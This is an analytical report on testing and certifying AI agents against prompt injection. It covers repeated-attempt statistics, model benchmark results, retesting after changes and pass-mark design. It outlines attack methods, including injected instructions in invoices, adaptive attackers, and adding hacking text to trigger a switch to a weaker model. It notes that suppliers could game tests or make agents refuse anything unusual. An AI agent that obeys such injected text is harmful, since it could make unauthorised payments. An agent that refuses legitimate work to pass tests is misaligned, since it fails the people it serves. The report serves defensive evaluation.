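Attempts on the same task tend to succeed or fail together, as in CAISI's repeated attacks. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a computer through its screen, succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the second figure would have been almost 100%. So 200 attempts on one task provide less information than one attempt on each of 200 tasks. In one of Anthropic's browser tests, for example, none of 1,100 attempts succeeded. If all were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.3%. But they covered 110 scenarios, with ten attempts each, and if only the scenarios count as independent, the bound is 2.7%.

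An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption more dangerously, by learning from each failure. Kurakin and colleagues' attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. With a constant chance of success per attempt, the second figure would have been about 26%, so the attackers seem to have improved with practice. Surviving the first 150 attempts would therefore have been poor evidence that a scenario would survive the next 150.

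An attacker also needs to find only one invoice that works. The same text may then work against every company that uses the agent, and succeed far more often than the average new attempt.

The upper bound therefore applies only to the attacks that the testers tried, but it is still useful for rejecting weak evidence. Even on the most generous assumptions, a supplier that reports twenty attempted attacks, none of them successful, has an upper bound of 14%.

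### Results for current models

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed results for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. The closest thing to a common test is a benchmark from Gray Swan, which runs public attack competitions. Gray Swan created it with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and model developers. It contains about 1,800 attacks from those competitions, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on several models. The attackers' goals include stealing data, destroying it and making unauthorised payments.

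The first three rows give the chance of at least one success within the stated number of attempts. The other rows give the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Model and test | Attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 15 per scenario | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 15 per scenario | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gray Swan benchmark | Fixed | 15 per scenario | 9.2% |
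| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Automated, from GPT-Red | Number not given | 0.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, programming | Automated attacker | 200 on each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%, or 2.05% with injection detectors |
| Claude Fable 5.1, programming | Stronger automated attacker | 200 on each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, or 12.80% with injection detectors |
| Claude Fable 5.1, operating a computer | Automated attacker | 200 on each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, with or without injection detectors |
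| Claude Fable 5.1, browsing | Attacks developed against an older Claude model | 10 on each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, or 0% with injection detectors and a check on actions |

The rates range from zero to 57%, and much of that variation comes from differences between the tests. The two programming rows show results for the same model on the same 40 scenarios, but Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose sixfold. Anthropic considers the second test much more permissive to the attacker than real conditions, because the attacker practised on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each.

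OpenAI's two figures for GPT-6 Astra also differ widely, at 0.21% in its internal tests and 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The number of attempts doesn't explain the whole gap. If each attempt had a 0.21% chance of success, fifteen independent attempts would produce at least one success only about 3% of the time. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for its internal tests and also trains the model against automated attackers that follow the GPT-Red approach, so the lower figure may partly reflect training against that kind of attack.

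Even the Gray Swan figures are not directly comparable. OpenAI's result is for a version with safeguards on, while Claude ran without its injection detectors. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had extra protections. Models that people attacked in the competitions also tend to do worse on the benchmark, because some of the attacks target them specifically. Anthropic leaves those models out of its comparison for this reason.

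A test of one model can also include answers from another. When Anthropic's safety classifiers detect a request about a sensitive subject such as hacking, they can pass it to an older model. In the first programming test, the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave 95% of the answers. Every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none was among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The 9.26% figure therefore describes what customers would get on those tasks, but it is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 performs alone.

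Figures from earlier in the year have similar problems. VentureBeat compared the spring system cards and found that Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 4.8 showed an attack success rate of 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models do too well on it.

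Results from one company's test over time are easier to interpret. In OpenAI's internal tests, indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The improvement is probably real, since it appears in both, but its size depends on the test. As TechRepublic points out, OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in actual use. To estimate that, a company would also need to know how often criminals attack, how skilled they are and what its own agent can do.

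### Retesting after a change

Quarterly tests alone could leave a new model untested for weeks. Anthropic announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), ten weeks after the September system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. The stricter version of the control therefore also requires outside tests after every change of model. If the supplier still offers the old model, the company can keep using it until those tests are finished.

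The tests needed depend on what changed. A new model does not change the payment software, so an automated rerun of the boundary checks is enough, but testers need to repeat the resistance test and the harmless tasks in full. After adding a new tool, testers need to start with the boundary checks, because the tool may provide another way to reach the money. They then need to add goals that the tool makes possible.

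Changes to the agent's instructions are easy to overlook because they don't change any program. But an administrator who adds "follow any special instructions in the supplier's covering letter" has given outsiders authority over the agent. The company should rerun at least a short resistance test after any edit to the instructions.

It also helps to keep every injection that has ever worked and replay them all after each change. OpenAI does this with jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and adds new rounds of automated attacks. Replaying old attacks takes little effort and catches old weaknesses that have returned, but it cannot find new ones. Google says it continuously searches for new attacks on the AI features in its Workspace office software, using internal and external programmes and specialist teams that simulate attackers.

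The model or its settings can change without the customer's knowledge. If a supplier's classifier passes jobs that mention hacking to a weaker model, an attacker might add text about hacking to an invoice to trigger the switch. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had let Claude reason before answering, because Anthropic's default had changed. The log in requirement 6 should therefore record which model answered, where the supplier reveals it, and test reports should list every setting.

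### Who should test, and what a certificate can contain

The company's own staff can do the boundary checks if they did not build the agent. Another competent person can repeat the requests and should get the same answers. Outsiders are a better choice for resistance tests, because the result depends on how hard the testers try, and employees of the agent's builder have a reason to stop early.

Outside testers also have conflicts of interest, since they may worry about losing the next contract if the supplier pays them. The agreement should let them choose their own attacks, guarantee that they can make the planned number of attempts, and require the supplier to give buyers the full report, whatever the result. Buyers should also check the test conditions. For example, Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to leave its blocking classifiers on, which makes the tested system closer to what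 customers use but limits what evaluators can learn about the underlying model. A second tester should be able to inspect the raw records, since even specialists make mistakes like the mislabelled runs.

An honest certificate for the accounts-payable agent might contain the following text, in which all the details are invented:

> Between 5 and 16 October, outside testers examined version 4.1 of the agent with the model, tools and settings listed in the annex. The surrounding software blocked all 60 requests that broke requirements 3, 4 or 5. Testers who knew the agent's design then made 600 adaptive attempts to inflate a payment, 20 on each of 30 tasks. The agent prepared an inflated payment in 9 attempts, on 4 of the tasks. It completed 291 of 300 harmless tasks. These results do not apply to other versions, models, tools or settings.

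The certificate should not describe the agent as "secure against prompt injection", because no test can establish that, even with a perfect score. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra never attacked decoy systems in one test, but adds that this does not establish how the model would behave elsewhere. The invented certificate is more useful to a buyer than a badge because it shows that the software enforced its limits, and that about 1.5% of skilled attempts would have produced an inflated payment that a clerk or the purchase-order check would have had to catch.

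### Whether to set a pass mark

The main objection to giving buyers a simple threshold, such as an attack success rate below 5%, is that suppliers would prepare for the test instead of for criminals. They could train on published attacks, hire testers who give up early, or make the agent refuse anything unusual.

Even if nobody cheats, a threshold can lead a buyer to choose the model that does much worse against a stronger attacker. In Anthropic's programming tests, the older automated attacker succeeded 2.68% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 9.26% against Fable 5.1, so a threshold between those rates would have passed only Opus 5. The stronger attacker succeeded 90.93% of the time against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1.

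When nobody tests a control, complying with it becomes a matter of paperwork. Assessors could check compliance with the card industry's rule on SQL injection, for example, without reading a single database query. Requiring a test without requiring a passing result is hardly better, since a company could fail badly, file the report and still comply.

Tests should apply their pass mark at the tool boundary, where the agent's tool calls are allowed or blocked. Preparing for the test does little harm there, because a supplier that adjusts its software until it rejects every unapproved payment has built the required control. The product should fail if even one unapproved payment goes through, whatever its overall success rate.

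To test resistance to prompt injection, a standard could require a minimum number of attacks, such as 600 adaptive attempts by testers who know the design, and disclosure of the result. The result should also affect what the agent may do. For example, if testers can inflate payments more often than the company has chosen to tolerate, a clerk has to approve every payment, however small. This is still a threshold, but a supplier whose agent exceeds it can still sell the agent with tighter restrictions, so the supplier has less reason to manipulate the test.

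Using new attacks in each round of testing would make it harder to tune an agent to the test. OpenAI already generates half the prompts in some of its jailbreak tests with an attacker it did not use to produce training data. Buyers could also pay testers a bonus for each forbidden outcome they achieve, to keep them trying.
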